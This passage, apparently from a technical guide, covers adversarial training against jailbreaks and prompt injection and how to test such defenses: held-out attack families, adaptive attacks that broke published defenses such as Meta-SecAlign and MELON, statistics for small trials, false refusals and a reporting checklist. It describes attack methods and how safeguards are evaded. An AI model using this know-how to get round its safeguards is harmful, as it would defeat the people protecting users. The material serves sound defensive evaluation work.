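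Latent adversarial training applies the same idea further inside the model, by perturbing the outputs of intermediate layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) notes that these outputs contain rich information about meaning and behavior. Perturbing them could cover attacks that look different as text but have similar effects inside the model.

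Training on continuous attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to every text attack. A small perturbation stays close to the original request, but a jailbreak that rewrites the request as a story replaces almost all its tokens and may lie far outside the norm bound. *MixAT* therefore combines continuous attacks with some text attacks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this combination works better than continuous attacks alone and takes about the same time to run.

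Representation rerouting, a related defense, gives reason for caution. It changes a model's internal representations to prevent harmful output. It substantially improved robustness in tests, but Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

Training on short attacks may also be enough to defend against jailbreaks that append a string of tokens to the request. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites a 2025 result that the length a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training. Doubling the training length would then protect against strings four times as long. The result covers only longer attacks of the same kind, not new techniques.

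### Choosing by budget

If a developer has a few observed jailbreaks and enough computation to fine-tune one guard, the best choice is to write variants of those jailbreaks. This makes sense as a quick repair after an attack, while the developer works on a broader defense. If the developer can change the language model's own parameters but can't run a long search for text attacks, continuous training is the better way to prepare for jailbreaks. Adding a few text attacks of different types to the training should cover some of the rewritten requests that small perturbations miss.

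For prompt injection, a developer with about 30 GPU-hours can run AutoPI's list without the rewriting step. On AgentDojo, this took 91,000 attempts and 29 GPU-hours, compared with 96 GPU-hours for the full version, and reached 26 of the 34 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis haven't tested whether training on the results helps, so the developer would have to test that.

PIPETTE is the best-supported choice for a developer who can also run reinforcement learning on the agent. Based on the GPU time per attempt measured for other tools, its 18,000 attacking runs would take roughly 3 to 73 GPU-hours, plus the time for grading attacks and training the defender. If that is too much to repeat, the developer can collect the attacks once and try several training methods on them.

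Training an attacker and many defenders together makes sense mainly for a company that already trains large models with reinforcement learning. Such a company can turn its existing training tasks into attack scenarios, as OpenAI did, and reuse the attacker on later models.

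## Testing a defense on attacks it was not trained on

A defense can score well on its training attacks and still have any of the kinds of overfitting described so far. To find out which kind it has, a developer can run five tests, each further from the training data than the last. The first test it fails indicates the likely cause.

| Test | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Training attacks on new images or tasks | The defense memorized its training inputs and needs more clean examples or earlier stopping |
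| Newly computed attacks of the trained type | It memorized individual attacks and needs more of them |
| Stronger attacks of the trained type | It depends on the strength used in training |
| Whole families of attacks left out of training | The training attacks cover too few techniques |
| Attacks adapted to the finished defense | It has weaknesses that attacks on the undefended model don't reach |

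The developer should also run every test on the undefended model, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. On CaffeNet, the Perturbation Rectifying Network did well against newly computed perturbations but poorly against stronger ones and against those from other algorithms.

For images, a stronger attack has a larger norm bound, more steps or more random starts. For language models, it usually has more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

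$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 78% chance of working at least once in 150 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the number of attempts still matters a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis found that Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo tasks on the first attempt and 87.4% within 100 attempts. Attack strength matters too. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* points out that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

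Before training, developers have to choose which attack families to hold out. For language models, they should sort the collected attacks by technique and set aside whole techniques, because a random split puts rewordings of the same technique in both the training and test sets. If a poor result on a held-out technique leads them to change the defense, that technique has become development data, and they need a different one for the final test.

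### Leaving out one attack at a time

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) ran this kind of test on five detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or fake. The three attacks, all with an l-infinity bound of 9, were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), four-step projected gradient descent (PGD), and FPBA, which also exploits frequency patterns in the image.

They trained every detector from scratch on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos. Attacked images made up a fifth of each training set, split equally among the attacks used. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified) on new videos from the same collection. The columns for one attack and for all three are averages calculated from the published results for each detector.

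| Test attack | No defense | Trained on one other attack | Trained on both other attacks | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 50.6% (FGSM), 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 31.1% (PGD), 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% | 1.6% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 29.5% (PGD), 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% | 1.8% |

A developer who tested the defense only on the attacks used in training would report attack success rates below 2%. An attack left out of training succeeds on 30% to 36% of images, which is still much lower than with no defense.

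Adding a second training attack helped a lot against PGD but hardly at all against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on PGD and FGSM together. Because the total share of attacked images was fixed, adding FGSM halved the number of PGD examples, and FGSM, the weaker attack, may have been a poor replacement. Training on more types of attack therefore doesn't guarantee better protection against a particular new one.

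The gains disappeared when Serrano and colleagues also changed the data. They tested the same detectors on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ doesn't include. On this dataset, training on two attacks made the detectors more vulnerable to the third. The held-out attack's success rate rose from 45.5% to 64.1% for FPBA, from 48.4% to 55.5% for FGSM and from 65.1% to 68.1% for PGD.

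Training on all three attacks didn't solve the problem either. Attacks on Celeb-DF-V2 succeeded 59.1% of the time on average, compared with 53.0% against undefended detectors. Training on the most varied mix, with all three attacks computed on all five detectors, gave 57.3%. If half the images are fake, these detectors did worse than random guessing, which would get 50% wrong.

Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in the training data. Performance on clean images did not reveal a problem. After training on all three attacks, a common score for separating real from fake images (50% for guessing, 100% for a perfect detector) rose from 79.8% to 82.1% on Celeb-DF-V2. A developer who expects new data in deployment should therefore test the detector on new attacks and new data together.

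### Attacking the defense itself

Serrano and colleagues computed all their attacks on undefended detectors. A real attacker may be able to study the finished defense and adjust the attack to it, which can change the result completely.

Borkar and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet by running the 2016 algorithm on the classifier and its defense as a single network, with access to the gradients of both. Without a defense, the algorithm reached its target fooling ratio of 85% in under two passes over its images and ended at 90%. With the Perturbation Rectifying Network in place, it still reached 87%. The defense had recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks computed on the classifier alone, but it gave almost no protection against an attack computed on both.

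The fooling ratio against feature regeneration was much lower, at most 42% after 600 passes. But Borkar and colleagues had first trained feature regeneration further on perturbations computed against the defense itself. They give no result for the Perturbation Rectifying Network after the same extra training, so the difference between 87% and 42% doesn't show which design is better.

Several ResNet-152 defenses were also attacked with sPGD, using perturbations computed against each defense. Accuracy was 73.1% with feature regeneration, 72.7% with shared adversarial training and 63.5% with ordinary adversarial training, compared with 27.0% for the undefended network. Feature regeneration had again been trained on this type of attack against itself, so a different algorithm with access to the defense might do more damage.

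For language models, the broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the attack, or human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

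One of the twelve was Meta-SecAlign. Its predecessor, SecAlign, was trained on two simple types of attack, and its developers reported that it also resisted stronger ones. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

The adaptive attacks by He and colleagues averaged only 12.5% against the same defense. The two studies used different setups, but attacks called "adaptive" also vary widely in strength, and an average can hide the most successful one.

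Another defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Automated attacks alone are not enough to test a defense. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find, although the human result combines attempts from a competition with more than 500 participants. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try breaking their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

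They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a language model that grades the results can be fooled. For agents, a program that checks whether the forbidden action took place is usually more reliable.

An adaptive attacker can always reuse an old attack, so adapting can't weaken the best attack available. If the measured success rate falls when the attacker adapts, the adaptive attack needs improvement. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes testing Gemini with adaptive attacks. According to SecurityWeek, these raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defenses in 16 of 24 cases. For the other eight, the best estimate of vulnerability is the higher of the adaptive and non-adaptive rates.

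### The weakest technique

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Let $R_c$ be the share of tasks on which a model withstands the best attacks that use technique $c$. If a developer tests a set $S$ of techniques out of the full set $C$, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

Adding attack techniques to a test can't raise the lowest robustness measured across them. Apart from sampling error, an incomplete test can therefore overstate worst-case robustness but not understate it.

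Even a model's lowest success rate against any single technique may overstate its robustness, because an attacker can use a different technique on each task. If two techniques each break 40% of tasks, with no overlap, the model withstands each technique on 60% of tasks but withstands both on only 20%.

An adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily find the technique a model is weakest against. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), cited by Damianakis and Psounis, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 60% against a general attacker but 36% against a single technique that the general attacker was free to use. The 60% figure therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 24 points.

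A defense can also lower the attack success rate without eliminating any technique. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests of three defenses with ASPIRE, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

The same argument applies to the channel through which an injection reaches the model. Damianakis and Psounis report that early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 became more vulnerable to pasted text after training on injections in tool results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

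The model may have learned to distrust instructions according to where they appear. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the differences developers need to handle, so some of the weakness probably remained at release. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement. Developers should therefore test each attack technique in every channel the model reads, including web pages, emails, tool results and pasted text.

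### How many trials are enough?

Adaptive attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often run them on only a few dozen tasks. In the 40-task comparison of attack collections, the most successful attack broke 11 tasks with one defense and 19 with another. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

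Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The interval is about 16% to 43% for 11 of 40 and about 33% to 63% for 19 of 40. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so the developer should calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the two sets of tasks were independent, that interval would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points.

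When both defenses face the same tasks, a paired test is usually better. It ignores the tasks on which both defenses succeed or both fail, and counts only those on which they differ. Suppose the 11 tasks broken with the first defense are all among the 19 broken with the second. Eight tasks then differ, and all eight favor the first defense. If the defenses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

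$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

If only five tasks are broken under both defenses, the first defense does better on 14 tasks and worse on six. The probability is then about 12%, so the evidence of a difference is weak. Both cases have the same totals, 11 and 19 broken tasks, so papers should publish the result for each task. Comparing the defenses task by task helps most when some tasks are easy to break and others are hard to break under any defense.

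A result of zero successes also needs an upper bound. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 40 trials, its true success rate could still be about 7%. A developer needs about 300 trials without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

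The trials also have to match the claim. Borkar and colleagues tested each network on 50,000 images but with only five universal perturbations. That is enough images to measure how well a defense handles those five, but even if it stopped them all, up to 45% of new perturbations from the same algorithm could still get through. This figure comes from the exact formula, because $3/n$ is a poor approximation for so few trials. Similarly, if the question is how the defense will handle a new technique, 1,000 rewordings of ten techniques are closer to ten trials than to 1,000.

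None of these intervals accounts for chance differences between training runs. Some one-step training methods produce a robust model in one run and a useless one in the next, so a developer comparing two methods should run each several times.

### Clean performance and false refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so robustness results mean little without a measure of how useful the model remains. For an image classifier, this measure is accuracy on clean images. For an agent, the developer should report the share of tasks completed with and without an attack, and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks.

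Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defenses that add checks around an agent. They replayed unchanged injections that had worked on the undefended agent. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, but the defenses lowered performance on clean tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Injections adapted to the defenses would probably succeed more often.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but blocks 1% of harmless prompts. It blocks about 105 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so ordinary that detectors couldn't flag them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

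The harmless test set should include cases that resemble attacks. For prompt injection, these could be documents with instructions the user has asked the agent to follow, such as steps for filing an expense report. An agent that has learned to ignore every instruction in a document would fail these tasks.

The developer should measure robustness and false refusals on the whole system, using the same version and settings for both. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 5.5 itself rarely refused harmless requests. But Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms from the separate classifiers that screen for misuse. A test of the model alone would miss those false alarms.

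### Reporting checklist

A report on a trained defense should include:

- the techniques and number of attacks used in training, and the families held out
- results for each technique and channel, with the worst one stated separately
- what the adaptive attacker knew, and how many attempts it had per task
- the share of tasks broken by at least one attack, including attacks by people
- raw counts, 95% intervals and results for each task
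- the number of training runs and how much their results varied
- clean performance, performance under attack and false refusals
- the same measurements for the undefended model
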